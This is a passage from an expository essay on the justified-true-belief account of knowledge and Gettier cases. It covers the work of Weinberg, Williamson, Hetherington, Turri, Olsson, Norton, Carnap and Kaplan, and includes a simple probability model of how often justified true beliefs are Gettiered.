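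The table applies this to forty imaginary verdicts. The JTB account has three parameters and conflicts with ten of the verdicts. Its rival, which adds a fourth condition, has six parameters and conflicts with two.

| Error rate | Score of the JTB account | Score with a fourth condition | Verdicts the condition must rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58.4 | 29.2 | 2 |
| 25% | 51.0 | 39.4 | 3 |
| 45% | 57.8 | 60.6 | 15 |

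The fourth condition is clearly worth having at the two lower error rates, but at 45% the JTB account scores better, which illustrates Weinberg's point. Still, the noise in this example has to be severe before it helps the account much, and Weinberg himself thinks people are fairly reliable judges. The choice of formula also matters. The Bayesian information criterion, which he also mentions, adds ln *n* for each parameter instead of 2. Under it, with forty verdicts and an error rate of 45%, the fourth condition would have to fit 28 verdicts that the JTB account gets wrong.

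All these figures depend on the number of parameters, and nobody knows how to count the parameters of a theory of knowledge. "No truth defeats the justification" could be one condition or several. So could "justified", since philosophers disagree about what it involves. Williamson points out that counting is not straightforward even in science. Georg Cantor proved that a single real number can encode a list of real numbers of any finite length, so someone could rewrite a model with many parameters as one with a single parameter. Williamson treats the count as a useful rule of thumb for something subtler.

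The preference for simplicity also does not necessarily lead to the JTB account. "Knowledge is true belief" is simpler, and Weinberg says that the JTB account would have to beat that theory too. It probably would if the justification condition accounts for enough of our verdicts about lucky guesses, but nobody has done the calculation.

### An error that nearly everyone makes

The toy calculation assumes that errors are random. If the JTB account were true and people made random errors one time in ten, about 90% of them would say that Paul knows his wife is in hospital. But on the contrast question, large majorities almost everywhere said that he doesn't. Random errors can't explain that at any rate below a half. If the majority is wrong, something systematic must be pushing people in the same direction. A thermometer above a stove always reads too high, and drawing a smoother curve through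 its readings doesn't correct them. To discover the fault, we have to learn about the stove.

Weinberg accepts that the Gettier effect is real and widespread. He suggests that people may be detecting something important other than a lack of knowledge. Having a belief that is true without luck is good in its own right, and philosophers could study it without making it part of the definition of knowledge. This would explain why people's verdicts are so consistent. But the experimenters asked whether Paul *knows*, so Weinberg still has to explain why people would mistake the absence of some other good for the absence of knowledge.

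Williamson agrees with much of this criticism of philosophers' methods. He compares the ever longer analyses of knowledge to the epicycles astronomers added to Ptolemy's system whenever an observation didn't fit. He also thinks that some mistakes about imaginary cases are universal, because everyone relies on heuristics, which are quick ways of answering a question that usually work. One heuristic, ignoring small differences, leads people to agree that taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, and so, step by step, that a single grain is a heap.

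Williamson therefore takes seriously the idea that a heuristic misleads us about Smith. To make it convincing, he says, a defender of the JTB account would have to do four things:

1. say what the heuristic is;
2. give independent evidence that people use it;
3. show how it leads them to say that people in Gettier cases don't know;
4. explain why "know" still refers to justified true belief, and not to something closer to the heuristic that is absent from Gettier cases.

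He knows of no promising attempt at any of these. The fourth looks hardest. If people apply "know" by a rule that excludes Smith, the straightforward conclusion is that the word doesn't apply to him. Weatherson could answer that justified true belief is the more natural property, but Klein and Williamson have given good reasons to doubt this.

Williamson goes further, saying that the JTB account already shows signs of overfitting because it joins conditions that have little to do with one another. He also argues that the account doesn't suit the way we use the concept. We explain what animals and small children do by what they know, such as where other creatures are, and it seems beside the point to ask whether they are justified. A reliabilist could reply that a fox with good eyesight is justified in believing that there is a hen in front of it, but this doesn't connect the fox's justification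 with the truth of its belief. Williamson concludes that knowledge has no correct analysis of the traditional kind, so a dislike of complicated theories need not lead back to the JTB account.

### Barely knowing

Stephen Hetherington did offer an explanation of why philosophers would misjudge Smith. In papers published in 1998 and 1999, he argued that Smith knows, but only just. As Turri sets out the idea, a person has "failable" knowledge if she knows something, but truth, belief or justification could have been missing while the other two were present. The more easily this could have happened, the more failable her knowledge is. Smith could easily have been carrying nine coins, which would have made his belief false, so his knowledge is extremely failable. According to Hetherington, philosophers rightly sense that it is much worse than ordinary knowledge, but wrongly conclude that Smith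 does not know.

The main objection, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has been that this is an odd way to talk about knowledge. Hetherington can reply that it is bound to sound odd, since hardly any knowledge depends on so much luck and we are not used to recognising it. He can also say that someone who nearly fails to know something still knows it, just as a student who passes an exam by one mark still passes.

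The comparison with the exam fits some Gettier cases better than others. Hetherington's *Knowledge and the Gettier Problem* distinguishes "dangerous" cases from "helpful" ones. Henry's case is dangerous because the barn facades only threaten his belief. He would have had the same justified true belief in the same way if nobody had built them, so he is like the student who nearly failed. Smith's case is helpful because the odd circumstance is part of what gives him a justified true belief. His belief would have been false without the coins in his own pocket, so he is more like a student who passed because the examiner added up the marks wrongly.

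Turri tests Hetherington's explanation on other near misses. If people tend to mistake barely knowing for not knowing, they should make the same mistake in these cases:

- Catherine is sitting outside, thinking about some tragic news, when she sees a cat in the yard. She is so preoccupied that she could very easily have failed to form the belief that a cat was there.
- An automatic door hits Dora's ankle and causes her serious pain. It could easily have given her only a slight knock, but she is a hypochondriac and would still have believed that she was in serious pain.
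- Courtney faces a firing squad. All ten rifles fail to fire, and she laughs that she is lucky to be alive. In most similar situations she would be dead, and would believe nothing.

All three women clearly know the fact in question, and nobody is tempted to deny it. William Lycan adds that when he judges that someone in a Gettier case doesn't know, he isn't noticing some vague defect and then mistaking it for a lack of knowledge.

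Hetherington could reply that Smith was in danger of holding the same belief on the same good evidence and being wrong, and that none of these women was. Had things gone differently, Catherine and Courtney would have had no belief, and Dora would have had no justification. Perhaps only Smith's kind of danger confuses people. But Henry was in that kind of danger too, and most people outside philosophy say that he knows.

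The opposite case is just as awkward for Hetherington. Suppose Brown has lived in Barcelona for thirty years and never leaves. Smith's belief that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona could then hardly have been false, so by Hetherington's measure Smith doesn't come close to lacking knowledge. But he still seems not to know. So people don't seem to be responding to how close Smith came to being wrong, though Hetherington's explanation requires that they are.

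Hetherington later gave up the claim that people in Gettier cases have knowledge, but he denies that this shows a defect in the JTB account, according to *Knowledge and the Gettier Problem*, a review of his 2016 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. On his new view, a belief is knowledge if it is true and well justified, and the person's evidence includes an awareness of any circumstance that would otherwise make it a Gettiered belief. Smith fails this requirement because he is unaware that Jones won't get the job. The reviewer objects that nobody could be aware of every relevant circumstance, and that Hetherington doesn't say which ones matter. The new view also makes part of justification what other philosophers would call a fourth condition.

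### Bad Mary

Turri's cruel version of Mary, Bad Mary, gives the defender another argument. If she knew that she was electrocuting her husband, she knew that he was at home, and so did the original Mary, who had the same evidence. Turri suggests that every person in a Gettier case may have such a bad counterpart, in which case they all have knowledge.

A critic can reverse the argument and say that since the original Mary doesn't know, Bad Mary doesn't either. Turri answers that this is much less obvious than the original verdict was, so the defender is in a stronger position. Another critic might say that Bad Mary "knew" only in the loose way medieval peasants "knew" that the earth was flat. But the peasants' belief was false, whereas Bad Mary's is true, because her husband really is at home. "Knew" also doesn't seem to mean just "did it on purpose" here. If it did, we could say that the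 hooligan knows he is destroying a barn but doesn't know that it is a barn, which sounds like a contradiction.

Turri sees more merit in the reply that we say Bad Mary "knew" in order to blame her. James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter found that people are more willing to say that someone knew an action would have a side effect when the effect is bad than when it is good. Turri cites this finding to support his argument, but it suggests that disapproval affects people's answers. To check, we could imagine that Mary has a button that relieves her husband's backache. Her evidence that he is at home would be the same, but we are much less tempted to insist that she knew.

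Turri's story may also mislead readers because Bad Mary hears her husband screaming in the living room moments after she presses the button. The scream gives her excellent new evidence that he is at home, and readers may mistakenly credit her with knowing this before she heard him.

A defender of the JTB account can't easily use both Turri's argument and Weinberg's. Weinberg reports experiments in which a harmful side effect led people to attribute knowledge even in Gettier cases, and he counts this as a distortion that makes their verdicts less trustworthy. Turri's argument works only if verdicts of this kind are correct. Turri concludes only that we should be less confident that Mary lacks knowledge in the original case.

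## How often justified true belief and knowledge come apart

If Smith doesn't know, the JTB account is false as a strict definition, but it could still be right about nearly all the beliefs people actually have. Whether it is depends on how often people have Gettiered beliefs, which are justified true beliefs that are not knowledge because they are true by luck.

If truth, belief and justification are all necessary for knowledge, then everything a person knows is a justified true belief, and the account never leaves out any knowledge. It also correctly excludes every false or unjustified belief. It is wrong only about Gettiered beliefs, which it counts as knowledge because they are justified and true.

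If one of the three conditions were not necessary for knowledge, the account would exclude some knowledge as well as count some beliefs that are not knowledge. For example, it would exclude Kate's knowledge of the date of Elizabeth's death if she knew the date without believing it, though cases like hers are unusual. It would exclude far more if foxes and small children know things without being justified, because they would have such knowledge constantly. Most epistemologists accept that all three conditions are necessary, however, so for them the account is wrong only as often as people have Gettiered beliefs.

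### Two improbable events

Olsson argues that Gettier cases are rare because they need "the consecutive occurrence of two improbable events". In the Ford case, strong evidence has to mislead Smith about Jones, and then Brown has to be in a city that Smith picked at random. If the two events are independent, their chances multiply, so events with chances of one in 100 and one in 50 would occur together once in 5,000 times. Olsson was defending reliabilism, but his argument applies equally to the JTB account.

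A single possible Gettier case would refute the account as a strict analysis, however rare such cases are. Their rarity matters only if the account is meant as an approximation.

Weinberg, in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*, also calls Gettier cases rare, but he means that people rarely *assess* such cases while aware of the facts that make them unusual. He suspects that most epistemologists have noticed only a few in their own lives. He also mentions that students often struggle to see how a Gettier case works, even when their grades depend on it, as a sign of how much assessing one differs from our usual assessments.

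People probably have many more Gettiered beliefs than anyone notices. To recognise one, someone has to know that the belief is true and that something was wrong with its basis, and people rarely have a reason to check the basis of a true belief. A traveller who reads the right time from a stopped clock catches her train and may never learn that the clock had stopped. The number of cases people notice matters for Weinberg's claim that we have little practice in judging them, but the accuracy of the JTB account depends on the total number, including those nobody notices.

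### A simple model

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, makes Olsson's argument more exact. Suppose a person relies on a source, such as a clock, and is justified in trusting it. The source fails with probability *f*, and she doesn't notice when it does. When it works, her belief is true and she has knowledge. When it fails, her belief may still be true by luck, with probability *r*.

Norton describes the possible outcomes in *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* (2026), using a man who sees that the clock on a tower reads noon. The clock may be working, it may have stopped and be wrong, or it may have stopped and happen to be right. In the model, these outcomes have the following probabilities:

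- knowledge: 1 – *f*
- a false belief: *f*(1 – *r*)
- a Gettiered belief: *fr*

The belief is justified and true with probability 1 – *f* + *fr*, so the Gettiered share of justified true beliefs is

*fr* / (1 – *f* + *fr*)

This share is never greater than *f*. Since *r* is at most 1, *r*(1 – *f*) is at most 1 – *f*. Adding *fr* to both sides gives *r* ≤ 1 – *f* + *fr*, so the fraction *r* / (1 – *f* + *fr*) is at most 1. The share is *f* times this fraction, so it is at most *f*. If a source fails one time in a hundred, at most one in a hundred of the justified true beliefs it produces is Gettiered.

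Suppose one in a thousand glances at a clock falls on a clock that has stopped. A stopped clock with a twelve-hour dial shows the right time for one minute in every 720, so *r* is 1/720. The Gettiered share is then about 1.4 in a million. Someone who looked at such clocks twenty times a day would form a Gettiered belief about the time roughly once a century.

People often notice when a clock is hours out, which prevents some false beliefs. This hardly affects the result, because nothing seems wrong when a stopped clock shows the right time, so people still form justified true beliefs that aren't knowledge.

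The share is much larger when the question is yes-or-no and the source is poor. Suppose you ask a colleague a hundred such questions. She knows the answer to ninety of them, but on the other ten her memory fails without any sign of it, and she is as likely to be wrong as right. If you believe everything she tells you, you will have about ninety pieces of knowledge, five false beliefs and five Gettiered beliefs. About 5% of your justified true beliefs will then be Gettiered.

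### When the second event is likely

The model also shows a weakness in Olsson's argument, because the source's failure has to be improbable but the event that makes the belief true can be almost certain. In Malmgren's version of the Ford case, Smith concludes from what he has seen of Jones that someone in the office owns a Ford. Suppose evidence like Smith's misleads people one time in twenty, and each of his 49 other colleagues has a one in ten chance of owning a Ford. The chance that at least one of them owns one is 1 – 0.9^49, or about 99.4%, so when Smith is wrong about Jones, his belief about the office is still almost certainly true.

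| Belief | *f* | *r* | Beliefs that are false | Gettiered share of justified true beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is 4:15 (from a clock) | 0.001 | 1/720 | 0.1% | 0.00014% |
| It is between four and five (from the same clock) | 0.001 | 1/12 | 0.09% | 0.0083% |
| The answer is yes (from the colleague) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5% | 5.3% |
| Someone in the office owns a Ford | 0.05 | 0.994 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

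The belief about the office is almost never false, but it is Gettiered about as often as the colleague's answers. In general, the vaguer a belief is, the easier it is to be right by luck. Relying on a broken detector for something rare can also make someone right by luck. Someone whose carbon monoxide alarm has a dead battery may believe, because the alarm is silent, that there is no gas in the house. She will nearly always be right, but only because the gas is rarely present.

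The model can also overestimate how many beliefs are Gettiered. Hans, who miscounted his audience by one, still seems to know that he has enough handouts. Baumann, in *Close to the Truth* (2020), suggests that Hans differs from Smith because he had a less precise method available. Hans could have estimated the number of people in each part of the room and reached the same conclusion, whereas Smith had no rougher way of finding out about Ford or Barcelona. It isn't obvious why a method that Hans didn't use should matter. But if Hans does know, some failures of a source don't prevent knowledge, and the true share of Gettiered beliefs is smaller than the formula gives.

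### Which beliefs to count

How often justified true beliefs fail to be knowledge also depends on which beliefs are counted. Gettier had Smith deduce three "either ... or" claims from his false belief that Jones owns a Ford, but Smith could have deduced any number. If he had used "or" to join that one false belief to each of a hundred claims that are as likely to be true as false, such as that Brown's telephone number is even, about fifty of the resulting beliefs would be justified and true but not knowledge.

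He could do the same with his true beliefs, though. If he knows that Anna is in the kitchen, he can also know that either Anna is in the kitchen or Brown's number is even. Suppose a proportion *f* of his beliefs are false, and he adds a hundred such claims to every belief. The same formula, with *r* equal to a half, then gives the Gettiered share of the resulting justified true beliefs, which still can't exceed *f*. But if he adds them only to his false beliefs, he can make the share as large as he likes. A useful estimate would therefore have to be based on beliefs people actually form, and few people form beliefs like these.

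Fake barns are a more serious problem for the rarity argument, because no source has to fail. Henry's eyes work perfectly when he looks at the real barn, so his belief counts as knowledge in the model. If he doesn't actually know that it's a barn, the threat of error alone can keep a justified true belief from being knowledge, and such threats may be common.

Suppose one banknote in a thousand is a forgery that no shopkeeper could detect. A shopkeeper who takes a genuine note believes, truly and with good reason, that it is genuine. The JTB account is wrong about every genuine note she takes if the forgeries in circulation prevent her from knowing this, as the facades are supposed to prevent Henry from knowing, and about none of them otherwise. If forgeries matter only when they are common enough, the size of the account's error depends on how common they have to be. Most people outside philosophy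 think that Henry knows, which is some reason to leave such cases out of the count, and the rarity argument is much safer without them.

On some theories, Gettiered beliefs are common even without forgeries or facades. In *Gettier Cases in Epistemic Logic* (2013), Williamson presents formal models in which a person knows less as the gap between appearance and reality widens. Suppose that when a thermometer correctly reads 20 degrees, its reader can know that the temperature is between 18 and 22. Then suppose it reads 20 when the temperature is 21. Everything looks the same to her, so she is still justified in believing that the temperature is between 18 and 22, and her belief is true. But because the reading is off by one degree, in a model of this kind she might know only that it is between 17 and 23. Since few thermometers are exactly right, people who believe as much as their readings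 seem to support would often have Gettiered beliefs.

*Motivating Williamson's Model Gettier Cases* (Nagel 2013) defends the assumptions behind these models as plausible idealisations of our actual situation. *Williamson on Gettier Cases in Epistemic Logic and the Knowledge Norm* (Cohen and Comesaña 2013) offers rival models in which traditional Gettier cases arise but cases like Henry's do not. Most people would probably say that the woman with the thermometer does know that the temperature is between 18 and 22. So how often beliefs are Gettiered depends partly on what knowledge is, and more data on how often instruments fail would not settle that question.

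### Deception and hard questions

The formula guarantees a small error only when *f* is small, and justification may help keep it small. Baumann points out that if Smith had merely guessed that Jones owned a Ford, he wouldn't have been justified, so this would not have been a Gettier case. A reliabilist can add that nobody is justified in believing a source that often gives false answers. This requirement keeps *f* low unless *r* is high, as it is in the office.

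Internalists can't rely on this, because on their view the victim of a deceiving demon may be as well justified as anyone else. For her, *f* is 1, so every true belief she has about her surroundings is Gettiered. How well the JTB account approximates knowledge therefore depends on what its defenders mean by "justified".

Ordinary deception also raises *f*, but it doesn't always produce many Gettiered beliefs. Suppose half the people you ask yes-or-no questions are dishonest, and you have no reason to suspect any of them. If the dishonest ones are skilled liars, their answers might be true only 2% of the time, when they get the facts wrong themselves. You will then have many false beliefs, but only about 2% of your justified true beliefs will be Gettiered. If the dishonest ones instead answer at random, half their answers will be true, and a third of your justified true beliefs will be Gettiered.

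Checking more sources helps only if their errors are independent. Norton's man in the square sees a second clock that also reads noon, so his belief seems to him better supported. But if a single master clock controls every clock in the square, and someone has set them all to noon during maintenance, the second clock is no additional check. His belief is just as likely as before to be justified and true without being knowledge.

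The approximation may be least accurate for hard questions, because even the best available methods can be badly wrong. In *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism* (2025), Norton agrees with Olsson, and for the same reason, that cases like the stopped clock are very rare in ordinary life. But in *Gettier-Like Cases are Successes of Scientific Progress* (2026), he argues that similar cases are "pervasive in the history of science". He calls them Gettier-like because he has to use substitutes for truth and luck. He counts a result as true if later scientists accept it, and as lucky if the method behind it also produced many results that they reject.

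One of his seven examples is Sadi Carnot, who argued in 1824 that the most work a heat engine can get from a given quantity of heat depends only on the temperatures of its hot source and its cold sink. Physicists still accept this. But Carnot thought that heat was a substance called caloric, which passed through the engine without being used up. In fact, an engine turns some of the heat into work. Norton thinks this mistake helped Carnot. If he had believed that engines turn heat into work, he might have imagined that a perfect engine would convert all of it and need no cold sink.

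John Dalton is another example. He was right that chemical elements consist of atoms, but his rules for working out how atoms combine led him to think that a water molecule has one hydrogen atom instead of two. James Bradley correctly calculated how the earth's motion shifts the apparent positions of stars, using a rule for adding velocities that fails for light. The correct rule gives almost the same angle, because the earth moves much more slowly than light.

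These examples show that people can reach important truths from badly mistaken assumptions, but not how often they do. Norton chose famous successes from the parts of science he knew best, and he doesn't say how many other discoveries he would classify as ordinary knowledge. Some of his cases may also be more like Hans's handouts than Smith's Ford. In 1929 Edwin Hubble reported that galaxies recede from us at speeds proportional to their distances. He had misidentified the type of star he used to measure those distances, so his figure for the ratio of speed to distance was six or seven times too high. But correcting the error multiplied all his distances by the same factor, so speed was still proportional to distance. Hubble could have reached that conclusion from relative distances alone, so by Baumann's test he may well have known it.

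Programming may be another field with many such cases. Somers, a programmer, reports in *The three-page paper that shook philosophy* that he meets them unusually often in his work. For example, a programmer might change a line of code, see an error disappear and conclude that the program now works. The program does work, but only because a colleague fixed the real fault a minute earlier. Large programs have many parts that change at once, so a test can easily succeed for a reason the programmer hasn't thought of.

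### The missing measurement

Nobody seems to have measured how often people have Gettiered beliefs. Weinberg acknowledged that the right studies could refute his claim that such beliefs are rare. He said he was working on such a study, but he doesn't appear to have published a result.

Such a study would be difficult, because people can't report which of their beliefs are Gettiered. As Norton emphasises, the man in the square has the same evidence whether the clock is working or not. Researchers would have to record what people believed and why, and find out separately whether each belief was true and whether its source had worked. This might be feasible for clocks or medical tests, where they could inspect the instrument and check the answer another way. It would be much harder for beliefs that rest on years of reading and conversation.

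They would also have to decide which cases to count. Blouw, Buckwalter and Turri, in *Gettier Cases*, argue that the term "Gettier case" covers such different stories that philosophers should replace it with more precise terms. Turri, in *Experimental Epistemology and “Gettier” Cases*, reports that people judge some of these cases much as they judge clear ignorance, and others much as they judge clear knowledge. A study that counted only the cases people treat as ignorance would probably leave out Henry's barn and the shopkeeper's banknotes. It could find a far lower frequency than a study that counted everything philosophers have called a Gettier case.

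## Using the account as a working definition

A definition can be useful even if it doesn't fit the everyday concept in every case. In 1950, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used this idea in a method he called explication, which means replacing an inexact everyday concept with a more exact one that works better for some purpose. A single counterexample can refute an analysis of the everyday concept, but it doesn't necessarily refute an explication, because an explication can depart from ordinary usage. So someone who agrees that Smith doesn't know in Gettier's cases can still propose justified true belief as a working definition of knowledge.

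### Carnap's four tests

The first step in an explication is to make clear which everyday concept it will replace. Someone explicating "true", for instance, would say she means it as in "what he said is true", not "a true friend". "Knowledge" also has several senses. Olsson (2017), in *Explicationist Epistemology and Epistemic Pluralism*, looked it up in the Oxford Living Dictionaries and found senses that included skills acquired through education, information held on a computer and awareness of a situation. The dictionary also listed "true, justified belief" as a sense specific to philosophy, more than fifty years after Gettier attacked that definition.

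The next step is to propose an exact concept and judge it by four requirements:

1. Similarity: it can take the place of the everyday concept in most cases, though considerable differences are allowed.
2. Exactness: it has precise rules of use that connect it with a system of scientific concepts.
3. Fruitfulness: it helps people to state general laws.
4. Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three requirements permit.

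Carnap's example was the concept of a fish. People once counted whales and seals as fish, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept, for which Carnap used the Latin word *piscis*. The narrower concept is more fruitful because zoologists can make many generalisations about its members, such as that they are cold-blooded, breathe through gills and lay eggs. These generalisations have exceptions, since some sharks bear live young, but they would have many more if whales and seals were included. The new concept is also similar enough to the old one, because it still covers trout, cod and herring.

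Weatherson used whales to argue that people had been wrong about what their word "fish" applied to. Carnap's method allows us to say instead that the old concept did cover whales and that zoologists replaced it with a better one. Similarly, someone who explicates knowledge as justified true belief doesn't have to say that most people are mistaken about Smith.

As Olsson points out, explication also avoids an old puzzle about analysis. Saying that knowledge is justified true belief seems uninformative if "knowledge" and "justified true belief" have the same meaning, and false if they don't. An explication doesn't claim that the meanings are the same, so the puzzle doesn't arise.

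### Reliability as a rival

Olsson uses Carnap's tests to compare the JTB account with reliabilism, which defines knowledge as true belief from a reliable process. The two accounts differ only if "justified" means something other than "reliably formed".

Olsson thinks Gettier's counterexamples aren't a serious problem for either. An explication only has to match ordinary usage in most cases, and he thinks Gettier cases are too rare to prevent that. He calls them "the whales of epistemology". They resemble knowledge because the person usually relies on a good method, and they resemble ignorance because they involve error and chance. Zoologists decided how to classify whales by comparing the advantages of different classifications, not by consulting their intuitions, and Olsson thinks epistemologists should do the same with Gettier cases.

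This comparison supports Carnap's method better than it supports either account. Zoologists removed whales from the group, but the JTB account still counts Gettiered beliefs as knowledge. An epistemologist who followed the zoologists' example could find a concept that excludes Gettiered beliefs, such as Turri's, more fruitful.

Both accounts do well on simplicity, since each adds one short condition to true belief. Keith Lehrer, who said he was following Carnap's method, ended up with a definition that takes thirteen clauses to state. Critics of reliabilism reply that its simplicity is deceptive, because it gives no rule for classifying the process behind a belief. If a woman forms a belief by reading *The Economist*, the process can be described as reading *The Economist* or just as reading, and the first may be reliable while the second is not. Philosophers call this the generality problem.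 Olsson answers that a definition has to specify what knowledge is, not how to recognise it, and that the JTB account likewise gives no method for telling whether a belief is justified.

He thinks reliabilism does better on exactness, because reliability is a statistical notion. How reliable a process has to be depends on the context. For example, a reliable way of disposing of nuclear waste has to fail less often than a reliable way of disposing of garden waste. He says that "justified" has no comparable place in any exact science.

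But the generality problem returns here in a more serious form. Suppose that 95% of the beliefs a woman forms by reading *The Economist* are true, but only 60% of those she forms by reading in general. A belief she forms from the magazine then has two exact reliability figures, and statistics gives no way to choose between them. Olsson cites psychological evidence that people tend to agree, without prompting, on middle-sized categories such as "seeing" and "hearing". That may explain why people agree in ordinary cases, but "seeing" covers both recognising a friend across a table and recognising her across a dark field. Justification is also less inexact than Olsson suggests. Egré and colleagues built reasons into a formal logic, although they had to leave the key word "adequate" undefined.

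Olsson claims that the concept of reliably formed true belief is fruitful because it figures in several statistical laws. Someone with such a belief is more likely to gain further true beliefs than someone whose belief is merely true. Such a belief is also more likely to last, and people whose true beliefs last tend to act more successfully over time.

The law about further true beliefs rests on some everyday regularities. People tend to meet the same kind of problem again. The method they used before is usually still available, they tend to reuse it if it caused no trouble, and a method that was reliable once will probably be reliable again. Suppose, for illustration, that a person meets the problem again with probability 0.8, the method is still available with probability 0.9, and she reuses it with probability 0.9. The chance that she uses it again is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65%. Her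 chance of gaining another true belief from it is then about 58% if the method is right nine times in ten, and about 32% if it is right only half the time.

This argument shows that reliability is a fruitful concept, but it gives less support for combining reliability with truth. A woman whose reliable method misleads her today is nearly as likely to get true answers from it tomorrow as if it had been right today. The error matters only if it causes trouble and she stops using the method.

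Olsson knows of no comparable laws for the JTB account, and he offers his conclusion as a conjecture. But one candidate is that a person with good reasons for a true belief will probably keep it longer than someone who guessed, because she can answer objections to it. Socrates suggested something like this when he said that true opinions run away unless their owner ties them down. Psychologists could test this candidate as easily as Olsson's laws.

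How well an account matches ordinary usage depends on more than Gettier cases. Reliabilism allows dogs and infants to have knowledge, which is difficult on an internalist version of the JTB account. But simple reliabilism also implies that Norman knows where the President is and that Mr Truetemp knows the temperature. People talk every day about what children and animals know and never encounter cases like Norman's, so reliabilism probably matches more of ordinary usage. The JTB account may still be the better choice where people need to examine one another's reasons, as in a courtroom.

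### Several definitions for several purposes

In *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*, Weinberg doubts that Carnap's method will persuade many epistemologists, because most of them want to know what knowledge is and may not care which definition would be convenient. P. F. Strawson had similarly complained to Carnap that a scientific replacement changes the subject for someone who wants to understand the everyday concept. Olsson compares an explication to a scalpel, which is a better tool than a pocketknife in an operating theatre. The comparison is a good defence of explication for specialised purposes, but it doesn't help someone who wants to understand the everyday concept.

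Weinberg also thinks the tests are hard to apply. Someone has to judge which theory is simpler or more fruitful and decide how much similarity to give up for it. Philosophers who now disagree about cases might start to disagree about elegance. In his 2017 paper, Olsson concedes that Carnap gave no rule for weighing the requirements, except that simplicity matters least. It would be just as rational to prefer fruitfulness to similarity as the reverse.

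Weinberg suggests that, in Carnap's framework, the question of what knowledge is doesn't need a single correct answer. Philosophers could keep several definitions and use each for the tasks it suits. Olsson welcomes this. A programmer may need a very exact definition, while a rough one may be enough for a general discussion of what people can know. On this view, a defender of the JTB account can no longer call it *the* definition of knowledge and has to say which tasks it suits.

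Greco (2023), in *Idealization in epistemology*, takes a similar view of epistemology as a whole. He argues that epistemologists, like many scientists, work with simplified models and probably can't do better. Roussos (2024), in *Daniel Greco's Idealization in Epistemology*, explains that Greco recommends being a "modest modeller", who works with a collection of partial models and doesn't expect to unite them. Epistemologists often change the details of a story and object that a model gets the new version wrong. Greco thinks no simplified model can avoid such objections, because every one will fail in some case.

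Someone might use the JTB account as a working definition to describe how passengers learn the time from a station clock. If a critic then raises a Gettier case in which the clock has stopped, she can switch to a model that also represents whether the clock is working, much as a physicist who has been ignoring air resistance includes it when someone drops a feather. The critic's case counts against her only if she claimed that her original model would cover every variation of the story.

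Even on a modest view, some models are better than others, and Greco agrees. Roussos reports that Greco prefers models based on degrees of confidence to models based on outright belief, because they are simpler and more general. That preference counts against the JTB account, whose second condition is outright belief. Roussos finds the preference hard to reconcile with the more permissive parts of Greco's book, where the right description of a person's beliefs depends on the modeller's purposes. A defender of the JTB account could use the permissive parts and reject the preference, but she would still need a purpose for which her model works better than the others.

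### Kaplan's challenge

A definition that excludes Gettiered beliefs would be more complicated, so it should have some benefit. The philosopher Mark Kaplan argued in 1985 that it has none, because the difference between knowledge and justified true belief doesn't help someone who is trying to find something out.

Suppose Smith wants to check whether he knows that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. He can ask how good his evidence is and whether it supports the belief. If he is satisfied, he will conclude that the belief is true and take himself to know it. He can't also check whether his justified belief is true only by luck, because his evidence would be the same if it were. If he found out that Jones's car was rented, he would have a reason to reconsider, but only because he would have lost his justification. So Smith would do the same things whether he was seeking knowledge or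 well-justified belief.

One problem with this argument is that it seems to apply to truth as well. Smith can't tell from the inside whether a justified belief is true, and advice to believe only truths wouldn't change what he does if he already follows good evidence. Yet nobody concludes that inquirers should be indifferent to truth. Kaplan's defenders can answer that false beliefs have bad results. A passenger with a false belief about the time may miss her train, while one who reads the right time from a stopped clock is as likely to catch it as one who knows the time.

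The difference can still guide other people. A station manager who discovers that the clock has stopped will send someone to repair it, even if the last passenger to read it was right. It can also guide the passenger once she finds out, since she will stop trusting the clock and check the beliefs she based on it. Kaplan is right only about the person with the Gettiered belief, and only while she is unaware that anything is wrong.

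Millar (2011), in *Why Knowledge Matters*, gives inquiry a more demanding aim, arguing that it fully succeeds only when the inquirer knows the answer and knows how she knows it. Otherwise, she is in no position to regard the inquiry as finished or to vouch for the answer. This explains why Smith would be dissatisfied if he learned all the facts, even though he had been right about Barcelona. Kaplan could reply that until then Smith would have vouched for his belief with a clear conscience. Millar's argument therefore shows that a Gettiered inquiry falls short, but not that the inquirer could have done anything about it.

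### The burglar

If Kaplan is right that the difference has no practical importance, knowledge may be worth no more than justified true belief. Most people assume it is worth more, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kaplan can explain this assumption because the two are very easy to confuse. Almost everyone who has one has the other, so people may be crediting knowledge with benefits that justified true belief would bring on its own. The encyclopedia also names Earl Conee as a critic of Kaplan's view.

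An example of Williamson's suggests that knowledge does have a practical advantage. A burglar spends all night ransacking a house, although the risk of being caught grows with every hour. A good explanation is that he *knew* there was a diamond in the house. Saying only that he had a true belief would explain it less well, because that belief might have rested on a false one. If his only reason was an informant's tip that a diamond was under the bed, and the house's only diamond was really in a study drawer, he would have looked under the bed, found nothing and probably gone home.

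If the burglar had good reason to trust his informant, this second version is a Gettier case. He has a justified true belief that there is a diamond in the house, but he inferred it from a falsehood, and he loses the belief when he discovers the falsehood. The burglar who knows has no such falsehood to discover, so he is more likely to keep searching and to find the diamond.

Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, state the general claim behind the example, that for a significant range of actions, whether a person acts is more closely correlated with her knowing something than with her believing it truly without knowing it. They reply that explanations in terms of belief do just as well in the cases Williamson considers. The two burglars differ in what they believe, since one thinks the diamond is under the bed. Someone who knew this could predict,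 without asking whether he had knowledge, that he would give up early.

Williamson can answer that we often don't have such details. If all we hear is that the burglar knew there was a diamond in the house, we can expect him to be persistent. "He knew" is a useful summary, even if a full list of his beliefs would explain the same behaviour.

For someone choosing a working definition, though, Williamson's comparison isn't quite the relevant one. He compares knowledge with true belief that *falls short* of knowledge. The JTB account's definition covers both knowledge and Gettiered beliefs, so the question is how much worse it predicts behaviour than knowledge does. If a share *g* of justified true beliefs are Gettiered, then

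P(stays | justified true belief) = (1 – *g*) × P(stays | knows) + *g* × P(stays | Gettiered)

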